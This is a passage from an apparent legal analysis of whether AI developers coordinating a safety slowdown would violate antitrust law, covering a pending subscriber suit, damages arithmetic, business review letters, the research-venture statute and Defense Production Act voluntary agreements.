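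### Agreeing with someone is not always making an agreement

The companies' best argument is that four people stated the same opinion, which doesn't amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbor's territory might make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had good reasons of its own to stay in its territory. It held that a plaintiff must state facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior by rivals is not enough.

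The Court also said the trial judge could read the whole newspaper article behind the chief executive's remark. A judge who does the same in *Buist* will find that Amodei's call for limits on progress comes just before his warning that some of the coordination would need government support. An offer to coordinate once the law allows it is different from an offer to start now. Nobody named a speed, a date or a test result at which to slow down, so it's hard to see how one company could have accused another of breaking the deal.

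The subscribers have more evidence than the telephone customers did, because Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. But rivals can work together for weeks on test methods or reports of dangerous incidents without discussing how fast to improve their products. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker still. Lehane did not mention it as a partner, so the main public evidence against it is Musk's three-word post.

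The race described in the first section helps the plaintiffs. Courts treat a company's action as a sign of agreement when it would make no business sense unless rivals did the same. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. In the July statement, the companies' own senior employees describe the pressure not to slow alone. If all four companies now slowed down, a plaintiff could quote those employees to argue that the companies would not have done so without a deal.

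That argument needs an actual slowdown, which the plaintiffs cannot yet show, although the developers' talk of slowing together is on the record. Most conspiracy cases begin with the opposite problem, in which companies have behaved alike but there is little evidence that they talked.

### Counting the damage, and who pays it

The plaintiffs concede that the agreement, which they date to September 2026, had not affected any product when they sued, because a new model takes months to develop. They argue that it had already changed what the companies planned to invest in and release. That may be enough for a court order, since Section 16 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, lets a private plaintiff seek one against a threatened loss, but damages under Section 4 require a loss that has already happened.

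Suppose the agreement is real and does slow the models down. In an invented example, 20 million subscribers receive a service worth $1 a month less than it would otherwise have been, for six months:

20,000,000 × $1 × 6 = $120,000,000

Trebled, that is $360 million, before attorneys' fees.

The $1 figure is very hard to establish. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the agreement and what subscribers would have paid for the difference. Comparing the models before and after September 2026 would mislead if research had become easier or harder for other reasons. The economist could use a developer outside the agreement as a benchmark, but that developer might have different hardware and staff. If the true figure were ten cents, the trebled total would fall to $36 million. Courts require much stronger proof that a plaintiff lost anything than of how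 much it lost. They accept a fairly rough estimate of the amount because they don't want a wrongdoer to benefit from uncertainty that it caused.

Each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the harm the conspiracy caused, including the harm to its rivals' customers. Suppose one of the four companies has only 2 million of the 20 million subscribers. Its own customers lost $12 million, or $36 million when trebled, but the plaintiffs can collect the full $360 million from it. It can't make the others pay their share, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives defendants no right to contribution from their fellow conspirators.

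Settlements make this worse for any company that hasn't settled. If the other three companies each settle for $20 million, the court trebles the damages before subtracting the combined $60 million, and the last company faces $300 million. So even a company with a small market share and a weak link to the alleged deal has a strong reason to settle early. A general counsel asked to approve a joint restraint has to consider the losses of the whole industry's customers.

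### Where the case stands

The companies did not immediately comment when the suit became public. By October 3 all four had received the complaint, but none had responded in court, and the judge had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was scheduled for December 23. If that timetable has held, the case is still at its opening stage in early December 2026.

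The defendants' obvious first move is to ask for dismissal under *Twombly*. If that fails, the plaintiffs can demand emails, agendas and release plans, which would show whether the defendants agreed far better than anything on social media. To reach a trial, the plaintiffs would need evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. The defendants might also try to send some claims to private arbitration, depending on what subscribers signed. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim in a different lawsuit by ChatGPT users, over Microsoft's cloud-computing deal with OpenAI. The theory in that case was too different for the ruling to be much help in predicting the outcome of this one.

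### What a developer can say and do before it has protection

Even if *Buist* fails, it shows how a plaintiff's lawyer will read a chief executive's posts. The risks differ a great deal from one kind of conduct to another:

| Conduct | Risk without protection |
|---|---|
| Delaying one's own model and giving one's own reasons | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Asking Congress for an exemption, alone or with rivals | Low, though a plaintiff may quote the request |
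| Admitting outside evaluators and publishing their findings | Low, if each company still decides what to release |
| Writing safety tests with rivals | Moderate, and higher if the talks turn to release plans |
| Publicly offering to slow down if rivals do | Considerable, because it reads as an offer |
| Agreeing with rivals on dates, speed or computing power | High |

An offer to coordinate with a rival can violate antitrust law even if it is made publicly. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a conference call with stock analysts to tell his main rival how a price war could end. The FTC treated the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition and did not have to show that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably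 did so has a similar form, although it concerns safety rather than prices.

Altman could have announced that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators and given OpenAI's reasons without naming Amodei. The safety benefit would have been the same, and the plaintiffs would have had one fewer statement to cite as an acceptance. A company that decides to slow down should also record at the time why the decision made sense regardless of what its rivals did. If it can't honestly write that record, it was probably counting on them to slow down too.

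The companies' next steps pose a bigger risk. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the body writes tests and publishes results, the companies can defend it with the refrigerator case. If its members also agree on how quickly models may improve, they will have supplied the agreement that the plaintiffs in *Buist* are struggling to prove.

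Careful phrasing would not help A, B, C and D, because their contract states the restraint in writing. They could instead leave the contract as an unsigned draft and jointly ask the government to approve it. *Noerr* should protect their request to Congress, but not a delay they quietly begin while waiting for an answer.

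## Asking the antitrust agencies for clearance short of immunity

Before signing their draft contract, A, B, C and D can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over the agreement. They can also notify the government of their joint testing under a statute that lowers the damages they could owe, or wait for the federal agencies to publish new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These options require no new law or presidential finding, but they don't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

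### How a business review works

The Justice Department has been willing for decades to review business plans in advance. It follows a short regulation:

1. The companies write to the head of the department's Antitrust Division. They can ask only about conduct they propose, and they must supply all relevant data, every operative document and an account of any oral understandings.
2. The division asks for whatever else it needs and can make its own inquiries, for example by calling customers.
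3. It then states its present enforcement intentions, declines to take a position, or responds in some other way. In a favorable letter, the department writes that it has no present intention of challenging the conduct.
4. It makes the request and its answer public, and within 30 days the supporting documents too, unless the companies have persuaded it to keep some of them confidential.

A review often takes months, which Just Security considers too slow when companies need to cooperate urgently. Four companies negotiating a long-term contract could probably wait. But the answer covers only the companies that asked and the plan they described, so they would have to ask again if a fifth developer joined or if they added a threshold for cyberattacks. The FTC's advisory opinions are similar and also slow.

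The department can still sue later. According to the regulation, though, it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure, which should reassure executives worried about prison. Civil policy is less stable. In 2015 the department cleared a patent policy proposed by the IEEE, an engineers' standards body. In 2020, under a different administration, it warned in a second letter that people had misread the first and that parts of the first were out of date.

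A letter does not bind customers or state attorneys general, because the Justice Department can't waive a right to sue that Congress gave them. A judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Plaintiffs can also read the public file. If C had submitted a forecast of how the delay would affect its prices and had failed to keep it confidential, the subscribers' lawyers could use it as evidence.

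### What the department cleared during the pandemic

The best evidence that a review can be fast comes from 2020. That March the two agencies issued a joint statement on COVID-19, one of several targeted statements that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, supplemented their general guidelines. The Justice Department promised to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving all the information it needed. Eleven days after the announcement, it cleared a plan by five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to speed up deliveries of masks and gowns. In July it let six drug companies exchange information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, but not about prices.

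Madhavi Singh proposed the same procedure for AI in an April 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. She was concerned about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to it to find and fix security flaws. She argued that a review could establish whether the security reasons justified restricting output, how long the exclusivity should last, and whether the partners were using the model to improve their own products. She thinks a favorable letter greatly reduces the chance that the department will sue.

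The pandemic letters are a weaker precedent for a pause, because the medical companies wanted to get more goods to customers sooner. The letter that came closest to a limit on output, in May 2020, concerned a National Pork Producers Council plan to help farmers kill hogs that closed slaughterhouses could not take. But those farmers had nowhere to sell the animals, whereas A would have plenty of customers for a model it withheld.

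Another 2020 letter, unrelated to the pandemic, better shows what reassures the department. It concerned Avanci, which licenses many owners' 5G wireless patents as a package. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the department thought the platform unlikely to harm competition, and an important safeguard was that each owner could still license its patents separately. The equivalent in AI would be to leave each developer free to release a model that had failed the test, which would remove the pact's main promise.

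The department might therefore clear the joint testing and decline to take a position on the withholding. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October 2026 that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Neither antitrust agency can grant such an exemption on its own authority, and an administration that regards the request as an attempt to keep out competitors may not want to issue a favorable letter either. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November thought the business review letter well suited to the problem, but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

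### Paying for a loss once instead of three times

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what private plaintiffs and states can recover, which a letter can't do. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits and the per se rule were holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

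A court must judge a joint venture covered by the Act under the rule of reason, even if the plaintiff sues under a similar state law. To limit damages as well, the companies must send the Justice Department and the FTC a notice naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, but the companies don't need anyone's approval. From then on, a plaintiff who wins a suit over conduct within the scope of the notice recovers only the actual loss, with interest and the costs of the suit. A defendant that wins can sometimes make the plaintiff pay its legal fees.

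In the earlier example, the Act would cut the subscribers' recovery from $360 million to $120 million, before interest and legal fees. The pressure to settle would fall even more. If three of the companies settled for a combined $60 million, the fourth would face $60 million instead of $300 million. A company with few customers and a good defense might then be willing to go to trial.

### Is an agreement not to release a joint venture?

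The Act defines a joint venture broadly enough to cover most of what safety researchers want to do together. The definition includes the systematic study of observable facts, the experimental testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably cover companies that jointly design attacks on their own models to find weaknesses, or that exchange technical benchmarks. The outside testing that A, B, C and D have planned should qualify too.

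But Congress wrote two exclusions that would cover their promise to withhold a model that fails. The first is for any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a party's products. The second is for most restrictions on selling products that the venture did not develop, and on the parties' other research. The second would apply because each of the four developers builds its own models, and it would probably cover a joint pause in training too.

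The Act's wording seems to rule out the four developers' promise fairly clearly, even if the companies argue that the promise is part of the testing because there is little point in looking for dangerous models and then selling them. The Act lets competitors exchange information about prices and costs when their venture reasonably requires it, but it contains no such general allowance for limits on sales.

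Even if the promise qualified, the companies could still lose. Under the Act, a court applying the rule of reason considers "all relevant factors affecting competition," so it would have no more reason than before to count lives saved. The Act would reduce what the companies have to pay if they lose, without making a loss much less likely.

A standards body would not solve the damages problem either. An organization that develops standards through open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal, can file its own notice and limit its liability to single damages. But Congress did not extend that limit to competing companies that take part in the work and stand to benefit from it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch the standards body they have been planning, and a court finds that its standards violate antitrust law, the body might owe single damages while the three companies owe treble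 damages.

The Act also suits formal projects better than quick conversations. It guarantees the rule of reason to companies "making or performing a contract." The four developers would have a contract, but two researchers discussing a newly discovered flaw usually wouldn't. Felstead proposes amending the Act, which only Congress could do, to cover safety delays that companies agree on through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

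### The old guidelines and their missing replacement

The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors contained "safety zones," within which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies whose combined share was no more than 20 percent of any affected market, unless their agreement was illegal per se. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Four developers with most of the market would have been far outside the first zone and would have had trouble finding three comparable rivals for the second.

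The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said mainly that the guidelines did not address new technologies such as AI, and that the safety zones risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE answers that the zones never conferred immunity and only explained which collaborations the agencies were unlikely to challenge. ICLE is right, but this also means the companies lost little formal protection when the guidelines were withdrawn.

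Two FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, objected to withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement. Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" when the FTC and the Justice Department opened their joint inquiry on February 23, 2026. He evidently wants new guidance, even though he distrusts AI companies that ask for an exemption. The agencies invited comments on topics including joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing. AI safety was not among the examples in their announcement, but several commenters raised it.

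### What commenters wanted for AI safety

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, asks for safe harbors in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) for shared testing of AI models, for open technical standards and for warnings about misuse. The safe harbors would not cover companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. Competitors that exchange their future plans for output and innovation would remain "highly suspect."

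That would help the companies the firm invests in and leave their largest rivals to the ordinary rule of reason. The firm has a reasonable argument for the distinction, which is that a startup can't afford a legal analysis of every project. It adds that big technology companies have often kept collaborating since the guidelines disappeared. If so, losing the guidelines has probably deterred those companies less than they suggest.

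The other three comments come from groups that generally favor free markets and limited regulation. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a scholar at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wants the agencies to say that they ordinarily won't challenge joint research or efforts to set objective safety standards. He would also allow developers to coordinate on secure deployment, provided that safety isn't a pretext for a cartel. But he would leave "naked agreements" on price or output outside the safe harbor, so the four developers would still have to argue that their promise was a safety standard and not a bare limit on output.

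ICLE proposes restoring the 20 percent zone and adding a 25 percent zone for joint research, modeled on the European Union's. Neither would help four companies that together hold most of the market. ICLE's proposed safe harbor for sharing data would be more useful to them because it has no market-share limit. An independent third party would have to run the exchange, the data would have to be aggregated or anonymized, and the companies would have to leave out their current prices and future business plans and give others access on equal terms. An outside tester could easily meet the first condition. But a notice that A's next model has failed, and will therefore be six months late, would reveal a future business plan, which ICLE would exclude.

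The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, makes the most direct request, asking for a safe harbor that covers both AI safety and AI security. It hopes industry cooperation will limit the need for "heavy-handed regulation," so safety isn't its only interest. It quotes Abbott's exclusions with approval, which suggests that it doesn't want to protect bare output limits either. It also asks the agencies to update their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which stayed in place when they withdrew the guidelines. The institute argues that the statement covers technical details such as attack signatures, but doesn't adequately cover tricks for getting around an AI model's safeguards.

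Support for guidance extends well beyond free-market groups. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Law Reform Institute among those that asked for it, and Anthropic had already asked in 2023. But the agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December 2026. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing guidance as something they wanted.

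### What the four developers would gain

Suppose that A, B, C and D carry out their pact, a court finds it unlawful, and customers prove that the delays cost them $120 million:

| Tool | What the companies gain | Damages before legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable business review letter | The Justice Department is unlikely to sue | $360 million |
| Notice of the joint testing under the research act | Rule of reason for the testing, and single damages for any loss the testing itself causes | $360 million |
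| New guidelines like those the commenters want | More certainty about testing and sharing safety information | $360 million |
| Research act amended to cover safety delays | Rule of reason and single damages for the delay as well | $120 million |

The damages are lower only in the last row, which would require an act of Congress. The customers lost money because the models were late, and notifying the government about the tests does not protect the delay.

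The companies should probably still file the notice, since it is cheap and the testing might attract a separate lawsuit. A favorable letter would also be worth having, because it might deter a plaintiff's lawyer who expected the government to help prove the case, and it might persuade a judge not to condemn the pact summarily under the per se rule.

Asking for the letter carries some risk. If the department replied that it might sue, its answer would be public, and the companies would almost certainly look reckless if they went ahead. They can withdraw the request before the department answers, but it may keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose, including an investigation.

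## Using a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

The antitrust agencies can't stop a customer from suing A, B, C and D, but the president can give the four developers a defense that would defeat the customer's antitrust claim. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry toward military needs. Section 708 of the Act lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" that the government sponsors, approves and supervises, and rely on that approval in court. Recent presidents have used the section to help companies produce or distribute more of something, whereas the four developers want to hold something back.

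### From a presidential finding to an approved agreement

The section appears as section 4558 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The president finds that there are conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to programs that prepare for it.
2. The president sponsors the agreement or delegates the job to a Senate-confirmed official. That official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the attorney general's permission to begin.
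3. The sponsor issues rules for making and running such agreements. The attorney general must approve the rules, and the sponsor must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect.
4. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs and that representatives of the attorney general and the FTC's chair attend. The sponsor announces each meeting a week ahead, and anyone interested may attend unless the sponsor closes it, for example to protect classified information or trade secrets. A verbatim transcript goes to both antitrust agencies.
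5. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must then find that its purpose can't reasonably be achieved without any agreement or through one "having less anticompetitive effects," and must publish that finding.
6. The companies adopt a "plan of action," a documented method for carrying out the agreement, which needs the same two approvals. They keep records that the government can inspect, and a federal employee attends every meeting.
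7. The agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the attorney general repeat their findings. Either of them can change or end it sooner.

The president can skip some of the early consultation after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure." An agreement meant to prevent such an event couldn't use this exception.

The attorney general's finding in the fifth step makes this route very different from a lawsuit. A court would weigh only the pact's effects on competition, but the attorney general starts from the needs of national defense and asks whether a less restrictive arrangement would meet them. The developers' argument that none of them can risk stopping alone would hurt them in court, but it is directly relevant here because it explains why the country can't get the same protection without an agreement.

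### What the defense covers

The defense applies to "any civil or criminal action" under the federal antitrust laws, including the FTC's statute on unfair methods of competition, and under similar state laws. It can therefore be used against the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private customers. If subscribers proved that the pact had cost them $120 million, a successful defense would spare the companies an antitrust judgment of triple that amount, or $360 million. The defense would not affect a case under European law.

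The defense covers both drafting and carrying out an agreement, but only if the agreement was "initiated by the President." A, B, C and D have already drafted a contract among themselves. Even if an official adopted their draft, the defense probably wouldn't cover the conversations that produced it. They would have done better to take the problem to the government first and negotiate the solution with officials present.

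A company that raises the defense must prove that it followed section 708 and the sponsor's rules, and that its actions were within the scope of the approved agreement. Even if it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws."

There are several ways to lose the protection:

- The companies go beyond the agreement. If sales managers from C and D discuss subscription prices during a break in a testing meeting, that conversation has no protection.
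- They neglect the procedure, for example by meeting without telling the government.
- The government neglects its own part. The defense is unavailable unless the president or the sponsor "actively supervised" the agreement, and the companies have to prove that this happened.
- The government ends the agreement. Protection stops immediately for anything the companies do afterward. If A were withholding a model that day, it would have to decide on its own whether to continue.

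Government neglect is a realistic danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) admitted that it may have had too few trained staff to manage its use of the Act during the pandemic. An agency new to both AI and section 708 could easily have the same problem.

Some state-law claims might also survive. Class-action lawyers often add claims for unjust enrichment or violations of consumer protection law, and these are arguably not "similar" to antitrust claims. Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, a guide from the law firm White & Case, argue that the defense should cover such claims when they are substitutes for an antitrust case, because otherwise a plaintiff could defeat the statute's purpose by relabeling the complaint. They also think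 federal law would override any state law that interfered with an approved agreement. Both arguments are sensible, but the firm wanted the Justice Department to commit to supporting them in court, which suggests it didn't consider them settled.

### Customers who had a contract

Section 708 has a separate defense for breach of contract, which the antitrust defense does not cover. A developer sued for failing to deliver a new model by a promised date can argue that the breach was "caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. It must still do what it can to limit the customer's loss, perhaps by supplying an older model or helping the customer move to another service.

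Unlike the defense to breach of contract, the antitrust defense doesn't require an emergency, and section 708 doesn't define the word. Suppose the pact has been in effect for two years without incident when D's new model fails the test. The approved agreement would protect D from an antitrust suit over delaying the model, but a business customer with a delivery date could argue that there was no emergency. D could avoid the problem by reserving the right, in every customer contract, to delay a model that fails a safety test.

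### A permanent section in a temporary statute

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) confirms that Section 708 is one of four provisions that don't expire. Other powers under the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, while the Energy Department was organizing an agreement among nuclear companies. The Justice Department still approved an updated version of that agreement in April 2026.

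Those other powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. In October the administration was using the Act's funding to try to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, so the powers seem to have remained available. A future lapse could still complicate a voluntary agreement, because the Act's definition of "national defense" isn't permanent. Without it, a judge would have to decide what the phrase means in section 708.

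### Why Congress narrowed the original immunity

The first version of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, was much easier on companies. It gave them complete antitrust immunity for anything they did or failed to do at the president's request under a voluntary agreement. Toto and colleagues report that the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some among makers of tanks, artillery shells and military trucks.

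At least one early program restricted supply. In 1951 the Federal Reserve used section 708 to organize a program in which banks and insurers agreed to refuse loans likely to feed inflation. Congress barred new credit-control agreements in 1952 and lifted the bar in 1969, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The 1951 program is the closest precedent for the four developers' pact, since competitors agreed to withhold a product from willing customers because the government thought selling it would harm the country. But the program depended on an older wording of the statute, and Congress ended it after little more than a year.

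In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that companies had to prove. A Senate committee wanted to balance national defense against competition and wrote that antitrust immunity "should never be granted except in language that limits and narrows" it. Companies also had to show they had acted in good faith. In 1991 a House committee called that requirement vague and unreasonably difficult. Congress dropped it and instead required the plaintiff to prove an unlawful purpose. In 2009 Congress extended the life of an agreement from two years to five.

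### How long recent agreements took

Toto and colleagues describe how the best-known modern example began. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, and two weeks later delegated his powers under section 708 to the health and homeland security secretaries. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, already had rules for voluntary agreements, but it did not publish the final agreement, which let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate, until August 17. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December.

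The Energy Department had to write its own rules, which it issued in August 2025, three months after the president signed an executive order to rebuild the nuclear industry. It then formed a consortium of nuclear companies to increase the supply of fuel, from mining and enriching uranium to recycling it, and to end the country's dependence on foreign enriched uranium. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division approved an updated agreement and its plans of action, and the department announced the approval in a press release, *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*.

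The Pentagon's munitions effort shows how long the first step alone can take. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 11, 2026 memorandum in which the president found that conditions in the munitions industry might pose a direct threat to national defense. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defense industry, had been pushing for that finding for nine months. He wanted to bring together all 10 to 12 companies interested in making solid rocket motors to discuss how to approach the market, which he said they couldn't do without a legal framework. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* reports that he said voluntary agreements let suppliers "essentially collude."

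| Subject | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic supplies | President delegates his powers, March 2020 | Final agreement, August 2020 | Under 5 months |
| Nuclear fuel | Executive order, May 2025 | Updated agreement and plans approved, April 2026 | About 11 months |
| Munitions | Pentagon official begins pushing, about September 2025 | Presidential finding only, June 2026 | About 9 months |

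These intervals measure different things, so averaging them would be unreliable. But the pandemic agreement took nearly five months even though it had an unusually urgent purpose, broad support and an agency with rules ready. Section 708 would be too slow to cover a joint response if A finished a dangerous model tomorrow. It is better suited to a standing pact like the one between the four developers, which the government could approve before any model had failed.

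### Can an agreement to hold back count as national defense?

All three recent efforts aimed to get more goods to the people who needed them. A plaintiff would argue that section 708 permits agreements only for that purpose. The section's heading still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply," and the FTC describes the section's purpose as solving "production and distribution problems" that weaken defense preparedness. The Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), also refer to expanding productive capacity. Courts tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly, which would favor the plaintiff in a close case.

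The developers' best answer is that Congress removed the expansion of supply from the relevant sentence in 2009. Before then, voluntary agreements had to help defend the country through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply." Now they need only "help provide for the national defense." Congress kept the old heading, but courts generally don't let a heading override the text beneath it. The Energy Department's rules don't help the plaintiff much either. They refer to expanding supply "beyond levels needed to help provide for the national defense," which barely makes sense and looks like an accidental splice of the old and new wording.

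The Act also defines national defense broadly, to include homeland security, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure protection, and directly related activities. Keeping terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon should qualify as homeland security. H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act, would make it easier to qualify by adding preparation for public health emergencies to the definition. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

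Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), of the Institute for Law & AI, apply section 708 directly to AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They write that it could support agreements to follow shared safety standards, to pause, or to set an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. They suggest that such agreements could work like a voluntary licensing system until Congress created a real one. Felstead's two 2026 articles on safety cooperation discuss several other legal tools but not section 708.

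President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used another part of the Act to make developers report safety test results. Critics objected that the Act "is about production… not restriction." Bullock and colleagues reply that testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding, and that the Act's purpose is to promote the country's security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court ever decided the question.

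Their answer works better for testing a model than for withholding it. A factory holds back parts that fail its tests, but it doesn't normally need its competitors' agreement to do so. They also observe that when the government used its power to put its own orders first during the pandemic, it did so for the traditional purpose of stimulating production, not preventing it. That is a different power under the Act, but a plaintiff would find the history useful.

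A plaintiff could also argue that the defense does not cover declining to release a model, which is arguably an omission. Until 1991 the defense covered "any act or omission to act," but it now covers "any action taken" to develop or carry out an agreement. This argument is fairly weak, because Congress was trying to make the defense easier to use when it changed the wording. A neighboring provision still says that when the government ends an agreement, the immunity will no longer apply to any later "act or omission," which suggests that omissions are protected until then. The developers could also describe submitting a model to the tester and following the approved plan as actions.

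The developers have the better case on the statute's wording, but they might not find out whether a judge agreed until years after they began to delay their models. Courts rarely question a president's finding of a threat to national defense, but since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If a judge held that section 708 doesn't allow agreements to restrict supply, the companies would have no valid approval to rely on.

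The companies also could not defend themselves by arguing that they had trusted the government. Section 707 of the Act protects people who obey a rule or order that a court later strikes down, but under section 708, no other part of the Act creates an antitrust defense. The companies could then owe damages for every delay since the agreement began.

### The four developers look for a sponsor

The pact is most likely to fail before the procedure starts, because A, B, C and D need a senior official who wants to sponsor it. The commerce secretary would be a natural choice, and the homeland security secretary could argue that a biological attack falls within the department's responsibilities. But the administration has dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging", so it is unlikely to organize the cooperation itself. Republican officials were also among those who questioned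 the use of the Act in Biden's AI order.

Officials have also wanted to use the Act to get more out of AI companies, and in February 2026 the defense secretary threatened to use it to compel Anthropic. According to Lawfare, a separate part of the Act allows the president to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts, and perhaps to force a company to take on new work. A developer might hesitate to invite closer supervision under a statute that officials recently used to threaten another developer.

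The administration does treat some models as security risks. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) reports that worries about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models led to export controls on June 12, 2026. It also describes an executive order that lets developers give the government early access to a model for security testing. These measures would make it easier to justify a finding that AI poses a direct threat. They also give the administration less reason to sponsor a pact, since it can already examine some models before release and restrict their export without an agreement among competitors.

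### What would happen if a president agreed

If a later president is willing, the finding itself should be easy to make, because the president need only conclude that conditions "may" pose a direct threat. A test showing that a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon would be good evidence. The sponsor would then either adapt existing procedures or write new rules, which could add several months.

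At the public meetings, hospitals could explain why they need models that run on their own machines, and smaller developers could object to the test. The sponsor could close a session on how a model helps with a particular pathogen. Anyone who thought the government was withholding too much could ask a federal court in Washington to open the records, and the government would then have to justify keeping them secret.

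The attorney general's review would probably change the pact. The attorney general would first ask whether it would be enough to publish test results and let each company decide for itself. In response, the developers could cite the July 2026 statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. They would have more trouble defending the six-month limit, because the attorney general could reasonably doubt that national defense requires a rule that eventually lets unsafe models go on sale.

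The attorney general could also look for ways to reduce the harm to competition. An agreement that let A and B supply a delayed model to a few vetted hospitals, under strict security, would be less anticompetitive than one that withheld it from everyone. C and D would also find it harder to keep prices up while their rivals waited. Section 708 requires the participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry, so C and D would struggle to get approval for a similar pact without including any developers that publish weights.

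Once approved, the agreement would need a plan of action naming the tester, the threshold and the steps after a failed test. Adding a threshold for cyberattacks would require approval of another plan. Companies could make routine reports more quickly. The Energy Department's rules let a company meet the sponsor alone to hand over information, without the notice and public access required for a group meeting, as long as the antitrust agencies promptly get a copy. If an AI sponsor adopted the same rule, A could report a failed test the day it happened.

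But copying all of those rules would be a mistake. The Code of Federal Regulations allows any member of a nuclear agreement to leave by giving written notice, and cancels any term of the agreement that conflicts with the rules. With the same right, D could fail a test, resign and release its model within three days. The other three would know this from the start, which would bring back the distrust that made them want a binding pact.

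Section 708 itself doesn't give participants this right to leave. A sponsor could write rules that require a developer to complete any delay already under way before resigning.

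## Relying on state law or on a government request

If no senior official in Washington will sponsor their pact, A, B, C and D could ask a state to authorize it. They might also be tempted to start the delay because a federal official has privately encouraged them. A state can protect companies from federal antitrust law, although the AI safety laws of California and New York don't. Private encouragement from an official gives them very little protection.

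### How California lawfully held back raisins

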